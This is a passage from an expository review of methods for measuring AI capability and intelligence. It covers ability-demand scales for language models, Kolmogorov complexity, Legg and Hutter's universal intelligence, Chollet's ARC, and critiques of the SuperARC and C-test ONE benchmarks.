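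The ratings are least helpful for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC falls from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves few failures to learn from when a model gets nearly everything right.

Good predictions don't show that all 18 scales measure separate abilities. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 19 numbers give an AUROC of 0.742 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost the same as all 19. Using only atypicality, volume and unguessability gives 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. How long, unusual or guessable a question is therefore partly predicts whether a model answers it correctly in these benchmarks, though these features also correlate with the other demands.

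### Differences between models

The tested models ranged from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at quantitative and logical reasoning and at picking out relevant information, and even small ones showed some of these gains. Reasoning models also did better at modelling other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

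Among the Llama models, abilities rose with size but then levelled off, with little difference between the 90-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions. A single average would have shown that o1 was better than GPT-4o, but the ability profile also shows that larger models and longer reasoning improved different abilities.

### Human difficulty and a machine rater

The levels still depend on what people find hard. A task that is easy for people and hard for models, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam, would get a low rating even though many models would fail it. The method can expose this mismatch, because a scale that doesn't fit models will have a flat curve. The supplement reports, for each scale, how demand correlates with success on the questions where that demand is at least as high as any other. Higher demands went with lower success on every scale except spatial reasoning,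 and the correlation was stronger than −0.25 on 14 of the 18. Most of the scales are therefore informative about models, but this evidence doesn't support including the spatial one.

Another concern is that GPT-4o rated the demands, screened out faulty questions, marked answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was also one of the models tested. If GPT-4o misses a trap in a question, it will rate the question's demands too low, and similar models may miss the trap too. The ratings predict GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, but probably because GPT-4o is easier to predict, since the two methods that don't use the ratings also predict its results best.

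People can't fully check GPT-4o's work on hard questions. A researcher reviewed 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o had marked as surely wrong, and agreed with it on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't decide on the other 62%.

Correlated demands cause a different kind of error. Suppose every question at level 4 in logical reasoning is also at level 4 in metacognition. A model with an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 3 in metacognition would fail most of these questions because of its metacognition, and the method would report an ability of about 3 on both scales. Leaving out questions with a higher demand on another scale doesn't help, because the two demands are equal. In the actual ratings, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on such correlations, so adding questions with a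 different mix of demands can change a model's measured ability.

### Whether the scale stays fixed

Testing a new model does not change older models' ability scores. This is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index and factor scores, which both depend on the other models in the sample. Adding harder questions also doesn't lower any model's ability scores, provided the questions are rated correctly.

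The top of the scale is already too low for the best models, however. They still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so the level at which they would succeed half the time is above the levels tested. If a model succeeds on 90% of questions at level 3 and 80% at level 5, extending the logistic curve gives an ability of 8.4. If it succeeds on 85% at level 3 instead, the result is 13. To limit such swings, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20 and give this assumed point half of the total weight in the fit, so abilities above 5 depend partly on that assumption. The most accurate model in the study is o1, from December 2024, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by about 24 points.

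Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ group into levels 5 to 10+. Ratings below 5 would stay the same, so old and new results would remain comparable. But the link between levels and human success becomes hard to use at the higher levels. One person in ten million could do a level 8 task, and one in ten billion could do a level 11 task, but the world has fewer than ten billion people.

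The steps on the scale may not be equal either. Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. They interpret doubling the demand as halving the log-odds of success, but their logistic curve doesn't follow this rule. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds fall from 1.3 at level 3 to −1.7 at level 6, whereas halving would give 0.65. When a model's ability rises from 3 to 4, or from 4 to 5, it can cope with tasks that a tenth as many people can do, but this doesn't prove that the two rises are equal progress.

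A fixed scale also requires the rater and the questions to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues expect better language models to give better ratings, but if a new rater rated every question half a level lower than GPT-4o did, models tested on newly rated questions would appear half a level weaker. Evaluators could detect this shift by having both raters rate the same old questions. Ageing questions are harder to deal with. All 20 benchmarks were public by December 2024, so a question that was unusual then may since have entered newer models' training data. Its atypicality rating would be out of date, and those models' measured abilities would rise even if they had only memorised the answer.

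## Defining intelligence through algorithmic complexity

Unlike the demand scales, algorithmic information theory (the mathematical study of how briefly a program can describe an object) can grade tasks without reference to people. Researchers have also used it to write exact definitions of intelligence, but nobody can compute them, and each depends on choices that mathematics doesn't settle.

### The shortest program for a string

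Imagine two strings of a million binary digits. One alternates between 0 and 1 throughout, and the other records a million coin tosses. A program of a few hundred bits can print the alternating string, because it only has to print "01" half a million times. For the coin tosses, there is almost certainly nothing much shorter than a program that contains all million digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

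K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program written in binary, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Most strings resemble the coin tosses because there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits. Fewer than one string in a million therefore has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

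The value of K depends on U, since a machine with a built-in command for alternating digits would need a shorter program for the first string. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If V is another universal machine, some program of c bits makes V imitate U. Putting that program in front of any program for U gives a program for V, so

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The constant c is the same for every string. If it is 1,000 bits, switching to V raises the complexity of the million coin tosses by at most about 0.1%. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect c to be small for reasonable machines. But a short item on an intelligence test might have a 12-bit program, and even a small c can exceed 12 bits.

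No program can calculate K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because no program under a billion bits can print that string. Trying every short program in turn doesn't help, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. The length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity, but a shorter program may exist.

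### Why short programs should predict well

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff based a theory of prediction on program length. If we choose the bits of a program by tossing a coin, a particular program of length l comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the resulting output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Short programs dominate this sum because each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Suppose only two programs fit the digits so far, a 10-bit program that continues with 1 and a 15-bit program that continues with 0. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97%.

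Legg and Hutter find the same preference in ordinary intelligence tests. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, but the test's designers count only the simpler one as correct. This is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

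One argument for the razor is that short programs rarely fit data by accident. There are about a thousand 10-bit programs, so the chance that any of them matches a sequence of 40 coin tosses is about one in a billion. If one does match 40 binary digits of data, the pattern is probably real. But there are so many programs of 50 bits or more that some will match almost any such sequence.

Solomonoff's method can also make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the sequence. M then gives the sequence, however long, a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each correct digit as it arrived. Each time the method gave the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halved, so this can have happened at most 20 times.

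The guarantee is useful only if the world has short descriptions. If the shortest program for the data is ten million bits long, the method may make ten million such mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify a definition of intelligence, but supports their emphasis on decisions in many environments.

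### Test items graded by complexity

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used these ideas to build an intelligence test, the C-test. Its items are letter sequences like those in many IQ tests, but the difficulty of each item comes from a calculation instead of from people's results. Legg and Hutter reproduce several examples, including these:

| Complexity | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
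| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 10 | a, x, _, v, w, t, u, … | y |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

The item at complexity 9 moves forward three letters at a time. The item at complexity 12 interleaves two series, one going backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards (a, c, e).

Since K is uncomputable, the C-test uses Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. An 8-bit program that runs for 16 steps scores 8 + 4 = 12. Once we have a program that scores 12, we need to check only programs of up to 12 bits, for at most 2¹² steps each, so the search always ends. It can still take a lot of computation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

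Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado kept only items for which one explanation is much simpler than the rest. This gives each item a clear answer and makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only watches a sequence and predicts it, whereas success in the real world also requires acting, exploring and learning from the consequences.

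### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

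Their definition of universal intelligence adds up an agent's results in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
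- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a description of μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights favour agents that use Occam's razor, since simple environments count for more. Each weight depends on the environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still has a low weight.

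The definition ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else, so its Υ is low. An agent that chooses actions at random is also near the bottom. An agent that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation does better than both, and one that also remembers its previous action does better still. Legg and Hutter then add planning. In their playground example, resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward on every turn, while climbing earns nothing now and 16 times as much on the next turn, so only an agent that looks two steps ahead will deliberately climb.

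AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, achieves the highest possible score. It uses algorithmic probability to weight every environment consistent with its experience, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but researchers use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes "Universal AI" as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

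### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there were only three environments. Agent A is perfect in the first and useless elsewhere, while agent B is mediocre in the first and perfect in the other two:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

A's universal intelligence is 0.125. B's is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.031 + 0.001, or 0.095, so A leads. On another reference machine, the first environment could have a complexity of 5 and the second 3. A would then score 0.031 and B would score 0.142, so B would lead by more than four to one even though neither agent had changed.

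The invariance theorem allows this because it limits differences in program length, while Υ weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its program length. A two-bit difference, which is trivial for a string of a million digits, multiplies an environment's weight by four, and a 100-bit difference could multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰.

A designer could even choose a machine to favour a particular agent. Suppose the one-bit program 0 describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing otherwise, and that every other program starts with 1. All the other environments then share at most half the total weight. A device that always outputs "left" scores at least 0.5, and an agent that starts with any other action can't score above 0.5, however capable it is. Legg and Veness acknowledge that a bad choice of machine can cause serious problems, as Bill Hibbard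 pointed out in 2009.

Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, which would exclude one with a special rule for "left". They expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many kinds of environment. But several machines may be equally simple, and our agents A and B show how much the choice can matter for less capable systems. Markus Müller tried to identify a unique simplest machine in 2006, but Legg and Hutter concluded a year later that nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

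Another reply is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness say that AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine. In the example with the one-bit program, a good learner would soon discover that it should start with "left". Practice helps limited agents less, because they may be able to learn only some kinds of environment.

Legg and Veness also consider a complex machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that realistic problems would have short programs. This would make scores more relevant to practical work, but someone would have to decide which features of the world to build in. The choice of machine would then determine how much weight each task gets, as Q, the probability of each task, does in Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality.

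### Tests on simple agents

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed the anytime intelligence test in 2010. An examiner could stop the test at any moment and get an estimate, and a longer test would give a better one. They wanted it to suit any system, including animals, robots and extraterrestrial life. They also suggested balancing the rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

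A team that included both of them later compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The environments had three, six or nine states, and the team estimated their complexity with an ordinary file-compression program. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the algorithm, and suspect that the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. If an accurate test of Υ ranked people level with Q-learning, many readers would conclude that Υ doesn't measure what they mean by intelligence.

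Legg and Veness took a more direct route with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's rewards:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ), for programs p₁ to p_N

The formula needs no weights because a random process already produces short programs more often than long ones, so K doesn't have to be calculated. The programs are in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a command for random numbers. They discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in one turn, which removes endless loops but also some slow environments. Each program runs twice, once with its rewards reversed, so the random agent's expected score is zero.

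Legg and Veness tested a random agent, a simple agent that tracks the average reward for each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. They ran most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the scores followed the expected order, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and only MC-AIXI changed its place in the order, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search for good actions consistently raised its score. Letting it use a longer history seemed to help only up to a depth of about eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

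Matching the designers' expectations is early evidence of the kind Binet's scale had when its scores agreed with teachers' judgments. Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and the order of rewards and observations, and got similar results. But these are small changes to a single reference machine. They didn't try a machine based on the list-processing language Lisp, which would favour agents that handle lists well.

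Legg and Veness's samples also show that complex environments can matter more in total than their tiny individual weights suggest. Just over 60% of the random programs had more than ten symbols, and the pair found the behaviour of many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible. All the agents were simple by today's standards. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues have since applied algorithmic complexity to language models in *SuperARC* (2026).

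### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

Legg and Hutter would call an agent intelligent even if it earned high rewards in every environment by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. They "simply do not care" how it does so. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) takes the opposite view, arguing that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

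Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. He separates the learner from the program that it produces for a task. A chess program has skill, but the intelligence belongs to whatever learned or wrote the program. For tasks in a chosen range, or scope, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. The sum covers every curriculum C (a sequence of training experiences) that brings the learner to that level, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A learner that succeeds only sometimes therefore gets partial credit.

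The other three terms come from algorithmic information theory. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when it can use b. Let S be the shortest adequate solution to the task, L the learner before training, and R the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Then:

- generalisation difficulty, GD = K(S | R, L) / K(S), is the share of the solution still missing when we have both R and L;
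- priors, P = [K(S) − K(S | L)] / K(S), is the share that the learner contains from the start;
- experience, E, adds up the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step of training, again divided by K(S).

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, 500 of those bits are still missing given R and L, and two learners each start with 200 relevant bits. The fast learner needs to receive the other 800 bits only once, so its GD / (P + E) is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The slow learner needs repetition and takes in 1,800 bits before it solves the task, so its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25. The fast learner is twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up with the same skill. If a developer had built the whole solution into a third system, its GD, and therefore its score, would be zero.

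Chollet's account of generalisation seems to conflict with Occam's razor, because generalisation difficulty (GD) is above zero only when the shortest program that fits the training examples isn't good enough for the test. In his example, the training examples label −0.75 false and 0.15 true. A short rule, "true if above zero", fits both. The test point, −0.1, is true. The short rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

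Solomonoff's method conflicts less with Chollet's point than it seems to. Its predictions give some weight to longer programs as well as the shortest one. Its guarantee limits the total number of mistakes over a long sequence, so the method can still be wrong after two examples. Chollet's point matters most when a learner has little data and the test differs from the training.

### Whether a universal scale is possible

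Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, which gives simple environments more weight. They are right, but this makes the choice of weights, and therefore of reference machine, even more important.

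The limits of human ability give Chollet better evidence. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. He concludes that human intelligence is general only over a limited range of tasks, and that a useful test should state its range and compare machines with people within it. The scope and ω in his formula make this choice explicit. The formula still needs a reference machine for every K, and nobody can compute it either.

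*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea. Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to definitions that include efficient use of computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Chollet's main formula avoids this objection because it measures information, not brain size or computing power. Legg and Hutter's Υ also rewards fast learning to some extent, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

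### How far the ARC puzzles implement the definition

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, to follow his definition as closely as he could. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and has three attempts to draw the correct output for a new grid. One task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles.

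The design controls for experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. To control for priors, it relies on knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after. Of the 1,000 tasks, 600 are for evaluation, and 200 of those are private so that developers can't prepare for them. People wrote most of the tasks by hand. Chollet criticizes the C-test for using one program to generate its items, because a developer who worked out that program could solve all of them.

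However, an ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, so it measures skill and doesn't estimate GD, P or E. Chollet acknowledges that he hadn't quantified how much generalisation the tasks require or established that scores predict anything outside the test. He suggested a better format, in which the test-taker could keep asking for new examples and be scored on how much feedback it needed to solve the task reliably. This would come much closer to measuring efficiency.

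The evidence that people can solve the tasks was also limited in 2019. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. A task that half of such people fail would still pass this check seven times out of eight.

Controlling for priors is the hardest part to apply to language models. Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test of this kind to compare people with systems that have more built-in knowledge. A language model may have read thousands of similar puzzles and discussions of how to solve them before it sees its three examples. In his formula that knowledge would raise P and could lower GD, but the percentage of tasks solved does not account for it. Two systems with the same ARC score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

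*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and takes this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. But it compares costs, which depend on hardware and prices, whereas his formula measures information. A system could be cheap to run because its developers had already trained it on a huge number of puzzles.

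*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself called his claims for the test highly speculative and said that systems might pass it using unintelligent shortcuts. In one alternative he proposed, an examiner would take a game that a system already plays well, invent several new games that differ from it in important ways, keep them secret from the developers, and measure how much practice the system needs to play each one well.

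## Complexity-based tests run on language models

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so a test based on it has to use an estimate. The most ambitious such test for language models is SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2026 as a test for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They report that the leading language models score close to zero and that newer versions often do worse than older ones. They conclude that further progress will require symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs. Both the results and the conclusion depend heavily on how they estimate complexity and grade the answers.

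### Estimating complexity from small programs

The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a very large set of tiny programs and counts how often they output each string. This frequency approximates the string's algorithmic probability, and by the coding theorem the string's complexity is close to −log₂ of that probability. For example, a string printed by one in 512 of the programs that finish has a complexity of about 9 bits, while one printed by only one in 65,536 has a complexity of about 16 bits.

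Programs that never finish would normally prevent such a count. The programs in CTM are Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules. For the smallest of these, mathematicians know the longest that any machine can run before it stops, so any machine still running after that time will never stop. This maximum is known only for tiny machines, which limits CTM to short strings.

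The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends the estimates to longer strings by cutting them into blocks:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(block) + log₂ m], summed over the different blocks, where m is the number of times each one occurs

Suppose a 48-digit string consists of four 12-digit blocks, and CTM assigns each block a complexity of 20 bits. If the blocks are all different, the total is 80 bits. If they are all the same, the total is 20 + log₂ 4, or 22 bits, because a program could store the block once and repeat it.

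The choice of block size can change the result. A 60-digit string that repeats the same five digits 12 times splits into six identical blocks of ten digits, but into five different blocks of 12. BDM also misses patterns that are too long for its blocks. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give π as an example of a number that a program can generate although its digits show no statistical pattern. Yet BDM would give a long run of π's binary digits about the same complexity as a run of coin tosses, because the blocks repeat no more often than they would by chance.

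They acknowledge that over long distances BDM behaves like entropy, a purely statistical measure. They reply that the models already fail on short strings, where the estimate is most accurate. But the choice of reference machine also matters most for short strings.

### A formula for each string

For the main test, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave each model 100 short binary strings and asked for a formula that generates each one. They sorted the answers into four classes. For the string 010010010010, the classes would look like this:

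| Class | Example | φ if every answer is of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine model | Repeat 010 four times | Up to 1 |
| List of positions | Put a 1 at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11 | Up to 0.1 |
| Plain copy | Print 010010010010 | Up to 0.01 |
| Error | Anything that gives a different string | 0 |

The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are genuine models, lists of positions and plain copies. Each δ is meant to measure how well the answers in one class compress the strings. For each answer, the researchers divide the string's complexity by the answer's, using BDM values normalised for length, and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1. They then average the results for the class.

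Two rows from the results show how the formula works:

| Model | Genuine models | Lists of positions | Errors | δ₁ | δ₂ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.419 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 80% | 0.449 | 0.428 | 0.033 |

ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced every string but never found a rule. Its score of 0.042 (0.419 × 1 / 10) is the highest of the 28 language models. Claude 3.5 found a few rules but got most of the strings wrong, and it scored 0.033 (0.449 × 0.06 + 0.428 × 0.14 / 10).

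Whether ChatGPT-4.5 or Claude 3.5 ranks higher depends on the weight given to lists of positions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose one tenth so that such lists would count for more than copies and less than genuine models, but algorithmic information theory gives no reason to prefer one tenth to one twentieth. Halving the weight to one twentieth lowers ChatGPT-4.5's score to 0.021 and Claude 3.5's only to 0.030, which moves Claude 3.5 from fourth place to first.

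A plain copy is exactly as complex as its string, so the ratio of their complexities is 1 and δ is tanh(1), or 0.762. The results give this value for three of the six models that copied every string. ChatGPT-4.5's lists of positions have a δ of 0.419, so by this measure they compress the strings less well than copies do. They score higher than copies only because of the tenfold difference in weight.

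Normalising for length also seems to defeat the purpose of δ, since compression means making something shorter. The shortest program for a string has no regularity left, so the program's complexity is close to the maximum for its length. Suppose a 100-digit string has a normalised complexity of 0.5, and a model finds a 20-bit program for it with a normalised complexity of 1. The ratio of the two complexities is 0.5, which gives a δ of 0.46. A plain copy scores 0.762, although the program is a fifth as long as the string.

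Copying a string can be the right answer. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues divide their binary strings into random ones and "climbers", which are much longer than other strings of about the same complexity. Random strings rarely have a much shorter description, so a language model that recognises one and prints it has done as well as possible, but its answer earns at most a hundredth of the credit given for a genuine model of the string.

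### Fifteen scores of zero

Only CTM/BDM and AIXI, the ideal agent that nobody can build, score a perfect 1.000. CTM/BDM does so by design, because its table of short strings includes the small programs that print them, and the same table supplies the measure of complexity. CTM/BDM therefore already has the answers, and the gap between 0.042 and 1 is a poor measure of how far language models are from superintelligence.

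Human performance doesn't provide a reference point either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tests, but argue that people could in principle solve them given unlimited time. A low score therefore can't show that a model is below human level.

The claim that models are getting worse rests largely on 15 models that made errors on all 100 strings. They include ChatGPT-5 and 5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, the newest of which date from late 2025. If we take the results at face value, ChatGPT-5.2 couldn't copy any of these short strings of zeros and ones. ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reproduced all of them by copying.

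Fifteen models from eight companies had no answers marked correct, which suggests a fault in the prompt, the format of the replies or the software that checked them. Newer models may have tried to find a rule and failed where older ones used a safer approach, but they should still have got at least a few easy strings right. Asking the same models to copy the strings would help test for a fault. Without that test, the zeros are poor evidence that reasoning has declined. ChatGPT-4o, an older model, also scored zero, so the pattern isn't consistently one of decline.

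Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues checked how robust the scores were by drawing random samples of the 100 strings and recalculating φ, which barely changed. This was almost guaranteed for 22 of the 28 models, because each model's answers all fell into one class. If every answer is an error, for example, every sample gives zero. The check covers only the choice of strings, not the weights, the prompt or the marking.

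Models also scored higher on 90 sequences of integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model that recognises the primes or the Fibonacci numbers can supply a known formula. They therefore exclude integers from the main score. Memory probably explains some of the higher scores, but recognising a familiar rule in new data is also a large part of what a good mathematician does. A test that removes all such knowledge measures something narrower than general intelligence.

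### The argument for symbolic methods

In another of the paper's experiments, three time-series forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary strings. On climbers, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time and the other two about half the time, which is no better than guessing. On random strings, all three performed close to chance. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast these results with algorithmic information theory, which they say can accurately predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity". That is impossible for coin tosses, because no method can predict them correctly more than half the time on average.

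Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that progress requires symbolic methods, based on such comparisons and a mathematical proof that predicting well is equivalent to compressing data into programs. The equivalence explains why short programs are valuable, but it doesn't show which systems can find them. A language model that writes several programs, runs them and keeps the shortest correct one is also searching for short programs. They count document retrieval and agentic workflows as steps towards symbolic methods, and say developers are taking these steps without realising or admitting it. This definition is so broad that almost any future advance would confirm their claim.

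In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, said the paper's results fitted what he had argued for years. Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor of cognitive computing, called the arguments about the limits of language models compelling and thought BDM deserved further work. Both were commenting on an early version, a year before the journal accepted the paper, and neither added new data.

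### Sequences graded by a language model

Hernández-Orallo (2026), who helped design the original C-test and has since built a rival to SuperARC, is more critical. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, he objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of mostly binary sequences, treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination, and doesn't exclude sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. He finds it unsurprising that models in such a narrow setting mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

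His own test, C-test ONE, replaces the tiny Turing machine with a language model. A program is then an instruction in English, such as "the weekdays backwards", and the model runs it by following it. This makes rules that draw on common knowledge short, as they are for people. The difficulty of an item is

Kt = min [c(p | x) + log₂ τ], over every instruction p that makes the model continue x correctly

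Here x is the part of the sequence that the test-taker sees, c is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the instruction after reading x, in bits, and τ is the number of tokens (chunks of text) that the model processes to reach the answer. For example, the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N lists the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements. If the model gives the instruction "chemical elements" a probability of 1 in 1,024 and then needs 4,096 tokens, the difficulty is 10 + 12, or 22 bits. For 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the model needs no instruction, so the difficulty depends only on the number of tokens.

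A computer can create such items without being able to solve them, because it starts from the rule. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash generated 151 rules and wrote out their sequences. It also searched for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check because it could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Showing more terms often removes the ambiguity. Of the resulting items, 71 had a clear answer. The small open model Qwen3-14B could reach the answer to 51 of these with a hint, which gave a measure of their difficulty.

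Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. To succeed on an item, a model had to give all of the next five terms correctly. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The full difficulty measure isn't much better than simpler ones. The correlation is −0.78 without the number of tokens, and −0.68 using only the score for the visible terms, which is higher for long or unusual sequences.

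A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Estimated from the points where the fitted curves cross two thirds and one third, this is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer version did better in each product line that appears twice. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached about 102 bits and 3.1 Flash-Lite about 77, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly ahead of 3.6 Flash, at 144 to 141. This test differs from SuperARC and covers different models, but its results show no general decline in finding the rule behind a sequence.

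The hardest item in C-test ONE has a difficulty of 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted success is below one third at 190 bits. The test therefore has room to measure much stronger models, although it has few items in the upper range. This headroom is an advantage over benchmarks whose difficulty is known only after a model has solved them.

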